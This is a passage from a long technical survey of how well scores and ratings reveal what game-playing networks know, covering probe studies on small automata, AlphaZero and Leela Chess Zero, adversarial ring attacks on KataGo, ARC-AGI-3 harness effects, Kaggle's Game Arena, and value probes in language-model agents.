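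So a low score was a poor guide to whether the state was readable. But the correlation is across tasks that differ in number of states and in the score for random play, and some don't require knowing the state. These differences could hide a closer link between reward and knowledge of the state within each task.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) looked for that link in five kinds of recurrent network, including a GRU, trained on several small tasks. In one task, a clue at the start of a long corridor shows which way the agent must turn at the far end. They estimated how much information each network's memory held about the belief, which is the probability of each possible state given everything the agent had seen so far. Within each task, return tended to be higher when the memory held more of this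 information, with rank correlations from 0.30 to 0.67. In the corridor task, no network with less than about 5 bits of it reached the maximum return. Some of the correlation arises because both quantities rise during training, but the result still supports using scores to judge what a network knows about the state much more than the comparison across tasks does.

### A2C compared with PPO

Allchin first trained agents with A2C, a simpler relative of PPO. Their probe gaps were close to zero, which suggested that a reward at the end of an episode might not be able to teach an agent the state. To test this, Allchin planned a comparison with PPO in advance, on parity and on mod 3, a task where the symbols form a binary number that must be divisible by 3.

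The table gives averages for GRU agents over five runs. "Equal credit" means that training credits every action in an episode with the full final reward, while "discounted" gives earlier actions less. The scores for random play are calculated from the recursion.

| Training | Parity, score | Parity, probe gap | Mod 3, score | Mod 3, probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
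| A2C, equal credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, equal credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

PPO raised both the scores and the probe gaps. Training A2C for five times as many updates also helped on mod 3, where it reached a score of 0.95 and a probe gap of 0.34. On parity, its score stayed at 0.67 and its probe gap at 0.02.

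A2C scored no better on parity than an agent choosing symbols at random, which gets 0.66 or 0.67 (first row of the table), so A2C had not found a useful shortcut. The paper nevertheless describes the agent as stuck in a shortcut and presents this as its clearest case of reward without knowledge of the state. Wherever the average score was well above random play, the probe detected some trace of the state.

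The two measures also fell together as the counting got harder. For divisibility by 3, PPO's probe gap was almost as large as that of an agent also trained to predict the true state. For divisibility by 11, it was about a third as large, and PPO's score dropped from 0.94 to 0.46.

### Permutation automata and lost credit

Parity and mod 3 are permutation automata, which means that each symbol sends different states to different states. If two histories lead to different states, they still lead to different states after the same symbols are added to both. "Ends with 1000" is not a permutation automaton, because a 1 leads to the same state whatever came before it, so an agent can forget everything before the last 1. In parity, one miscounted symbol makes the agent's count wrong from then on, unless a second mistake cancels it.

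This makes the state hard to learn from a final reward. Suppose an agent has not yet learned to count, so its later choices don't depend on what came before. In parity, if the environment controls at least one of the remaining steps, the final state is equally likely to be even or odd whatever the agent does now. Over many episodes, the agent wins equally often with either symbol, so the reward doesn't directly favor either one during training.

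The signal survives only if the agent controls all s remaining steps, which happens with probability cˢ. With c = 0.5 and ten steps left, that is about one episode in a thousand. In the divisibility tasks the signal fades more gradually, roughly halving with each random symbol. This problem doesn't arise when an automaton moves permanently into an accepting or rejecting state, because later symbols can't undo what the agent did.

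The difficulty of parity comes from the random symbols that follow an action and erase its effect on the result. A late reward is not enough to explain it. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) analysed a mathematical model of an agent learning to pursue a moving target. Delaying the reward added only a fairly short phase of learning, while making rewarded actions rare could slow learning exponentially. Rare rewards don't explain the difficulty of parity either, because random play wins half the time.

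Labels at every step avoid this problem, as the supervised GRUs showed. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) also used such labels to train language models to give the state after each action in permutation tasks. It found evidence consistent with each model using one of two algorithms to track the state.

Allchin's argument describes an obstacle early in training but does not prove that learning is impossible. What an agent learns about the last few steps changes how it handles earlier ones, because the same network handles them all. An agent can also partly avoid counting. If it remembers that the environment has just added a 1, it can cancel that 1 by adding another when it next has control.

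### 153 new automata

Results on the original tasks suggested that permutation automata are hard, so Allchin tested this on 153 randomly generated automata with three to seven states. Before any training, Allchin used each automaton's transition table to predict whether it would be hard, then trained GRU agents on it with PPO in five runs.

The test counts the state as missing if the probe gap is less than half of the largest possible gap. For example, if the most common state accounts for 50% of steps, a probe with 70% accuracy has a gap of 0.2 out of a possible 0.5, so the state counts as missing even though the probe has found part of it.

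By this measure, 86 of the 103 permutation automata (83%) had a perception gap, compared with 20 of the other 50 (40%). Permutation structure is therefore a useful warning sign, but automata without it can also have a gap. Allchin found no structural property that explained the gaps in those 20. Adding a measure of how much the agent's choices could affect the result improved the prediction on the original tasks but not on the new ones.

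The result doesn't depend much on the type of probe. When a small neural network replaced the linear probe, it still failed to find the state in 103 of the 106 cases. Allchin also merged states that had the same value and the same best actions at every stage, and found the same 106 gaps, so the agents were not just ignoring distinctions that never matter. This check is conservative, since it would not merge the states in "ends with 1000", whose differences an optimal agent can ignore for another reason.

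### High reward without the state

Of the 106 automata with a missing state, only two had agents that reached 85% of the optimal reward. The typical agent with a missing state earned less than half of the optimum. The paper gives this result little emphasis, but it is the most important one for judging scores.

The agents reached 85% of the optimum on 28 automata, and the probe could read the state in 26 of them, so a high score was strong evidence that the agent had encoded the state. A low score was weaker evidence that it had not, because the other 125 automata included 21 planning gaps, where the probe could read the state despite the low score.

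Guessing that the state was present whenever the score was at least 85% of the optimum, and missing otherwise, would have been correct for 130 of the 153 automata. The permutation rule, used in the same way, is correct for only 116, but it can be applied before training.

This doesn't contradict the evidence from CoinRun, where an agent could earn the full reward without seeking the coin. Allchin kept only automata on which random play falls well short of the optimum, and a randomly generated automaton is unlikely to contain a convenient cue like the opponent's paddle in Pong. How much a high score reveals depends on whether the task offers another way to get it, and these automata mostly did not. Allchin also deliberately included many permutation automata of a kind that is rare among random ones, so the overall proportion of failures doesn't generalize beyond this sample.

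### Changing the task and the activations

Allchin tried to fix the agents' failure on mod 5, where the binary number must be divisible by 5. One change added a "hold" symbol that leaves the state unchanged. Another revealed the current state on a random 10% of steps, with or without an extra training task of predicting the next symbol.

| Version of mod 5 | Score | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.17 |
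| With a hold symbol | 0.89 | 0.27 |
| State shown on 10% of steps | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| State shown on 10% of steps, plus prediction | 0.93 | 0.47 |

Occasionally showing the state helped a great deal, and with the prediction task the probe gap matched that of an agent trained on the true state. The hold symbol raised the score almost as much but raised the probe gap much less. It also made the task easier, since an agent that has reached an accepting state can use its later turns to stay there. The experiment covers only one task, and the first two rows are based on three runs each.

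Other interventions tested whether agents use the state that the probe finds. In seven agents, Allchin shifted the activations toward a different state and checked whether the agent switched to the action appropriate to that state. Success rates were between 0.32 and 0.68, compared with 0.00 to 0.21 for random shifts of the same size, which is good evidence that these agents acted on the state. However, all seven had extra training to encode the state, so the result doesn't show that agents trained only on reward do the same.

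### Small tasks and a first test on language models

This evidence all comes from one independent researcher working with small, mostly artificial tasks. The original suite's counters have at most 11 states, and the checksum has 20. Allchin also derived automata from seven real records of processes such as loan applications and building permits. None was a permutation automaton, and agents learned them all. Checksums show that the hard structure exists in practical software, but nothing in these records suggests that it is common in office procedures.

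A preliminary test used Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight language models from 2024, without letting the models write out their reasoning. In the most informative version, the model had to make an eight-symbol binary number divisible by 7 and controlled 80% of the steps. Allchin calculated that an agent that saw only the last four symbols could reach 96% of the optimal reward. A nearly perfect score on this task would therefore not prove that the agent had kept track of the whole number.

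Five of six training runs reached about the optimum, but none stayed there, and four then collapsed below the level of random play. The test could not produce a clear case of high reward without information about the state, because the probe could already read the state from the untrained model with 87% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. After training, probe accuracy was only loosely related to reward. Two checkpoints of one model, saved a short time apart, reached 96% and 86% of the optimum, while probe accuracy was 100% on one and 46% on the other. A collapsed model reached only 6% of the optimum, but probe accuracy was still 78%.

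## Chess and Go programs with superhuman ratings

Allchin calculated the result of perfect play for the automata, but nobody can do that for chess or Go, so players are rated by their results against one another. By that measure, the best programs are far stronger than any human. Researchers have found sophisticated chess knowledge inside such programs, but they have also beaten a top Go program with a strategy that loses to amateurs.

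### What an Elo rating measures

The Elo system gives each player a number, R. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5, player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player has an expected score of 0.5 against an opponent with the same rating and 0.76 against one rated 200 points lower. After each game, a player's rating moves up or down in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. The formula also converts match results into a rating gap. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) matched two saved copies of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by playing itself. The later copy won 82.3% of the games and drew 13.6%. Counting a draw as half a win, its average score was 0.891, so the gap is 400 × log₁₀(0.891/0.109), or 365 points.

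A rating summarises results against a particular pool of opponents. If none of them exploits a weakness in a program, that weakness doesn't affect its rating. The rating formula also assumes that strength is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C even more often than it beats B.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to explore possible continuations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined only the network. Because AlphaZero was trained without human games, any human concepts in it must have come from its own play.

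The researchers probed for two sets of concepts. The first came from the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate positions, and included material (the value of the pieces), mobility and king safety. The second contained 116 concepts they programmed themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. They trained linear probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, for every layer and for copies of the network saved over a million training steps. Their baselines were the board itself, the untrained network and random labels.

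The probes predicted many concepts poorly until about 32,000 training steps, then improved rapidly. From 64,000 steps onwards, they could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an R² above 0.75 after ten of the network's 20 layers. They did poorly on some concepts, many of them about pawns, such as the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop. This may be a limitation of the probes, because their training pushed most of their weights to zero, which makes it hard to track pieces scattered over many squares.

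McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's formula can ignore such captures because the engine's search plays out the exchange, while AlphaZero's network seems to take some of them into account.

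The network's play changed along with the probe results. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between saved copies before seeing the other findings. He thought the 16,000-step copy evaluated material only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the 32,000-step copy. He thought later copies were better at predicting which attacks on the king would succeed. This matches a separate analysis, in which material began to predict the network's evaluations early in training, and king safety and mobility mattered much more from about 32,000 steps. However, McGrath and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so they can't show that the network uses these concepts to choose moves.

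### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine similar to AlphaZero. Its network is strong even without search, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. A network could reach that level by recognising patterns or by working out future moves, and the rating doesn't show which.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of future moves inside Leela's network, as others have done in Sokoban. The network is a transformer that keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight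 move.

They tested this with activation patching, which replaces some of a network's activations with those from a slightly different input. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network. They copied activations from the altered position into the original position, one square at a time. They used a version of Leela retrained to see only the current position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports that this version plays as well as the original.

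In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take its probability from 50% to 13%. The average for the most influential of the other squares was only 0.55. (These others exclude the first move's destination and the square that had been altered, which would matter without any look-ahead.)

A second experiment makes it less likely that the network marked h4 as important only because it recognised a common checkmate pattern, without computing what the rook would do there. Some of Leela's attention heads, the components that pass information between squares, follow the moves of a particular piece. Jenner and colleagues blocked information leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece that would land there. This lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the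 longer puzzles, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

A probe of Leela's network, given the destination of the first move, identified the destination of the third with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of a network with random weights. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solved and that had a single best line of play.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Leela looks ahead in some difficult positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, or whether it compares several lines of play. Even when Leela looks ahead, other factors may determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that learned priors, or general expectations about which moves are good, can override look-ahead in a chess network.

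### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

McGrath and colleagues probed for concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that people might not have. They took positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed and compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse ones. For each concept, they looked for the list of weights v with the smallest total size such that

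v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations along the better and worse continuations. The result is a direction in the activations that consistently favours AlphaZero's plan.

To find the useful directions, Schut and colleagues trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on new examples. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then discarded 27.1% of the rest because activations from AlphaZero's games represented them no better than activations from human games did.

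Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

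Overall, they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper's standard error of 0.12 looks too small, since results this mixed imply at least 0.3.

The study also had no control group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, so the participants may have learned to look for counterintuitive moves in general, a possibility that Schut and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment with the weaker network did include such a comparison, and the network learned less from random positions than from examples of a concept. So AlphaZero's activations contain information that can help another player, but the evidence that the grandmasters learned these particular concepts is preliminary.

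### Beating KataGo with a weak strategy

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a connected group is captured when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is trained much like AlphaZero. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an adversary, a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but could not access the network's weights.

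The first adversary caused KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked this strategy and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training. The second adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was often above 99% until just before the capture.

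These are the second adversary's results against KataGo without the block. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, so more visits mean more computation per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. More search helps, but even 10 million visits per move, which can take over an hour, does not solve the problem.

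The adversary is not a strong Go player, and human amateurs can beat it. But by the Elo formula, its 97.3% score against KataGo implies a lead of about 620 points, which would make it far stronger than any human. No single set of Elo ratings can fit both its wins against KataGo and its losses to amateurs.

People can use the same strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Others have since used ring attacks against several top programs. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs.

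### Three attempted defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to remove the weakness. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small fraction of its training games from positions with rings of stones. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network, whose small filters combine information from nearby points.

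The first two defences worked well against attacks that the programs had trained on. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against each defended program, which played with 65,536 visits per move:

| Defence | New adversary's wins |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three adversaries won by capturing rings. During the nine rounds, KataGo learned to beat each adversary, but then usually lost to a new one whose ring was a different size or had different stones inside. People find all these variants about equally easy to handle, so KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular kinds of ring rather than rings in general.

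The defences did make attacks harder. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training on a much wider range of attacks might eventually work. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how well later networks would do.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

The internal cause is still uncertain. KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that its convolutional network learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on large rings. For example, the method might pass information from stone to stone and count the same empty points again after going all the way around the ring. In a discussion of the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he pointed out that KataGo consistently fails on problems with a large ring but solves similar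 ones without it.

The vision transformer result shows that networks other than convolutional ones can have this weakness, though a transformer could also learn a faulty local method. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may rarely face opponents that build these positions, so it gets little training in judging them.

Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo's internal activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Training KataGo to resist the attack changed the same channels in a similar way. These channels are therefore good candidates for the cause of KataGo's misjudgement, but the researchers didn't test whether changing only them would correct it.

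Tseng and colleagues say that Go programs fail to represent rings. As with the Pong agents, the losses alone can't establish this, and the differences in layer 26 suggest that KataGo's network encodes some information about the ring.

### What a rating promises

A high rating arguably implies only good average results, which KataGo achieves. Go players had used it for years without finding the ring attack. Humans probably have blind spots too, but nobody has been able to search for them by training an adversary on millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion. Unlike the KataGo networks in these experiments, a person can also adapt after a loss.

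This is a good defence of the rating, and the attacks don't show that KataGo is weak at ordinary Go. But they show a failure that most human players don't share. A novice can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation, while KataGo still lost to new versions of it after training on many examples. Its rating predicts its results well against ordinary opponents, but not against someone who has studied its weaknesses.

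The chess findings don't rule out a similar problem. A network can encode king safety and look several moves ahead in the positions that researchers examined, yet badly misjudge a kind of position that rarely occurs in its games. The ring attacks don't show that AlphaZero or Leela has such a weakness at chess. To test for one, researchers would have to train adversaries against them.

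## Language-model agents playing games

KataGo and AlphaZero learned their games by playing against themselves. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and it starts with information about popular games because its enormous collection of training documents discusses them at length. Developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning on other tasks, and OpenAI lists reinforcement learning among the areas of research behind GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. The model's weights normally stay fixed during play, so it must infer anything new about the game from the text or images it receives.

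A language model also needs a program, called a harness, to describe the position to it, pass its reply to the game, and determine what it can remember on the next turn. Some harnesses give the model tools for running code or advice about strategy. The score therefore measures the model and its harness together, and changing the harness can change the score greatly.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its invented games

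Inventing new games can reduce the advantage of prior knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced 135 of them. Each takes place on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has at most seven kinds of action. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and how to win.

The score depends on how many actions the agent needs to finish each level:

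level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here a is the agent's number of actions and h is roughly the median among people who finished the level. An unfinished level scores 0. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human reference gets 25%, and the evaluation stops an agent that has used five times as many. (The paper's text caps the level score at 115%, but its formula squares the capped ratio and so allows 132%.)

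Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game. The game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. Suppose the human reference is 10 actions on every level, and an agent takes 10, 20 and 20 on the first three and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so its score for the game is (1 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 15, or 15%, although it finished three of the five levels. The total score is the average over all the games.

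The foundation took several steps to keep memorised solutions from helping. Its designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar symbols and resemblances to existing games. They also considered two new games too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. Official scores come from 55 hidden games. Another 55 are reserved for a competition, and the 25 public games don't count towards official scores.

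An earlier test had shown why this was necessary. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 on puzzles from its older benchmarks, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number, although the prompt had not mentioned colours or named the benchmark. The model had apparently learned the format from similar puzzles in its training data.

Hidden games prevent an agent from replaying a known solution, much as new levels did in CoinRun. Developers could still train an agent on large numbers of invented games in the same style, a possibility the foundation itself raises.

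Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in eight months. At launch in March 2026, the best model was Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.50%. If every game had five levels, an agent could get that score by finishing only the first level of four of the 55 games, as efficiently as the human reference. In May, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July. In November, it lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, so the benchmark can no longer separate the strongest models.

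ARC-AGI-3 still separates other models, including some with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older benchmark in which a model infers a rule from a few example grids. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 72.44% and 2.55%. Success at inferring rules from supplied examples is evidently a poor guide to how well a model explores a game for itself. Some of the gap could also come from the harness, which the results page does not specify.

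### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides the best evidence on harnesses. It tested the same model on the same hidden games with two different harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features of OpenAI's interface to preserve the model's internal reasoning between turns and to apply compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can continue from it.

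| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. The gain is 36 percentage points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Anyone who saw only the 17.5% score would have badly underestimated the model.

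The adapter contains no advice about the games. The most likely explanation is that under the Standard harness the model kept losing reasoning it had not written down and had to redo it. ARC Prize also found that when both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), which fits this explanation. Lost reasoning doesn't explain why Astra did better under the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with low effort.

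Memory settings also matter on a card-game benchmark run by Epoch AI, a research organisation, where agents rely on notes to keep specific information after each compaction. Epoch AI lets Claude Fable models hold more text before compaction than other models, because they are the only ones it has found to benefit significantly.

A harness can also contain its designers' solution to a game. Before launch, the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, it scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. The first result shows that the model could read the screen and choose suitable actions once it had a good strategy, but much of the credit for that strategy belongs to the harness's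 designers.

The ARC Prize Foundation at first excluded all harnesses from its official scores, arguing that a generally intelligent system should not need outside help. The models received a short prompt telling them that their whole reply would carry over to the next turn. That policy became hard to maintain. GPT-5.6 officially scored 7.78% to Opus 5's 30.16%, but The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, run with the latest interface and two additional settings, beat Opus 5. François Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation, replied that general-purpose settings open to every customer were fair, but harnesses built for the benchmark were not. The foundation now plans to report results from both the Standard and the Provider Adapter harness, labelling each result with the harness used.

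The launch and November scores therefore may not measure quite the same thing. The models did improve a great deal, since Astra reached 62.7% even with the Standard harness, but we can't tell how well the March models would have done with their reasoning preserved.

Astra's notes are unusual evidence of what an agent keeps track of. Researchers need a probe to find out whether an Atari network encodes the player's position, but Astra wrote down positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It may also have used information that it never wrote down. In a separate test that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, added programs for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. ARC Prize treats the results of that test as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

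With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The reference comes from members of the public whom the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles, so it represents a typical person who finished the level. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games are small and predictable and have definite goals.

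### Chess, poker and Werewolf

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science competitions, takes the opposite approach and uses games that people have written about for decades. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first three games, in which language models play one another without tools.

In chess, each pair of models plays 40 games, and the results determine Elo-style ratings with the weakest model set to 0. A model sees the position and the moves so far, but not a list of legal moves. If it fails four times in a row to give a legal move, it loses. The rating therefore reflects both strategy and the ability to keep track of the board. Weaker models made more illegal moves as games went on.

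In two-player Texas hold'em poker, each pair of models plays 20,000 hands. The score is the number of big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets) that a model wins per 100 hands. The models play every sequence of deals twice, swapping cards and seats, to reduce the effect of luck. In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion. The Werewolf rating separates a model's contribution in each role from the advantage of the role.

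Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues argue that these games are too complex for rote memorisation, and that stronger opponents will keep them difficult. In chess, all the models favoured the Sicilian Defence, so the researchers added a version that starts from one of 20 popular openings, and the ranking was similar. The ranking is therefore less likely to depend on one familiar opening, but popular openings are also the ones that people have written about most. A model can't have memorised every position that arises, but its chess rating still reflects both what it has read and how well it reasons, and nobody can tell from the rating how much each contributes.

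The published results cover models available in February 2026, which are several generations old. The table shows the nine models that have both a chess rating and a poker result in the paper's text.

| Model | Chess rating | Big blinds won per 100 hands |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | −15.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 5.5 |
| o3 | 1009 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 46.6 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27.1 |
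| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | −19.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 17.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 12.8 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only about 0.12, so a model's chess rating barely predicted its poker results. Gemini 3 Pro was the best at chess and among the best at Werewolf, but it lost money at poker, probably in part because it folded too often. It chose to put money in the pot on 55% of hands, compared with 96% for GPT-5.2, and folding that often is expensive when there are only two players.

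As in Atari, a few large results can also distort the poker average. Grok 4 has the third-highest average but a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Large wins in a few matchups raised its average, much as a high score on the game James Bond raised IMPALA-Macro's.

Marc Lanctot, one of the paper's authors, has since proposed a way to combine results from ten games by converting them into comparisons between pairs of models (*Schedule, Rank, Profile*, 2026). The method balances the games so that those with the most matches can't dominate the ranking. It also schedules more matches between models whose order is uncertain, which reduced the number of episodes by about 62%. Each game also gets a profile of the skills it requires. This seems useful because a single combined rank would hide contrasts like the one between Gemini 3 Pro's results in chess and poker.

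Prompts can affect what a game measures. The poker prompt, written with advice from professional players, instructs each model to maximise its expected winnings and to depart from theoretically optimal play only to exploit an opponent. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues included these instructions because a model might otherwise reasonably pursue another aim, such as protecting its money or playing entertainingly.

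### Good values and bad moves

A model with a low score may still have encoded information that it doesn't use, as in the planning gaps that Allchin reported in small networks. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in three open-weight language models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used two tasks that aren't part of a game suite.

In the first task, Grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map with obstacles. It sees only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. The agents often went back and forth between the same squares, and Qwen2.5-7B did this at least once on 81% of maps. The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that matches a description and receives a reward between 0 and 1.

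The researchers wanted to know whether the models encoded how good each possible action was. In Grid, they defined the value of a move as

V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g)

where sₐ is the square the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest path between them on the map seen so far, treating unseen squares as free. A linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the model's activations just before it replied. In WebShop there is no map from which to calculate values, so the researchers let the model continue 40 times after each of two product clicks and compared the average rewards. The probe then had to predict which click was better.

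The last two columns of the table come from a later experiment, in which the researchers used the probe to guide the agent. They show the share of 100 test maps solved in Grid and the average reward in WebShop.

| Task and model | Probe right, agent's choice wrong | Result without guidance | Result with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 14% | 30% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% | 64% |
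| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 59% | 68% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 0.358 | 0.452 |

In Grid, when an agent chose a worse move, the probe could nearly always identify a better one. The agent was right and the probe wrong in at most 1.8% of cases. In WebShop, the agents picked the better of the two products only about half the time, while the probe was right in 80% or more of cases. However, the WebShop results cover only pages where the model had chosen different products across repeated samples.

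It is less clear whether the models themselves had evaluated the actions. Another probe could recover the observed Grid map from the activations, with 96–98% of squares correct for the two models with clearly reported figures. A trained probe might therefore compute the action values from this encoding even if the model had not. The researchers compared their Grid probe with a rule that always moves closer to the goal, measuring distance in squares and ignoring obstacles. The probe did better where an obstacle required a detour, which is evidence that it drew on more than simple distance, but they did not compare it with a probe of an untrained network.

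They also tried to change the agents' choices by editing the activations. Pushing them in the probe's direction had weak and inconsistent effects. Luo and colleagues then tried a method they call Natural Value Transport, which learns how activations normally change when values change. It fits a matrix B so that

Δh ≈ B · Δv

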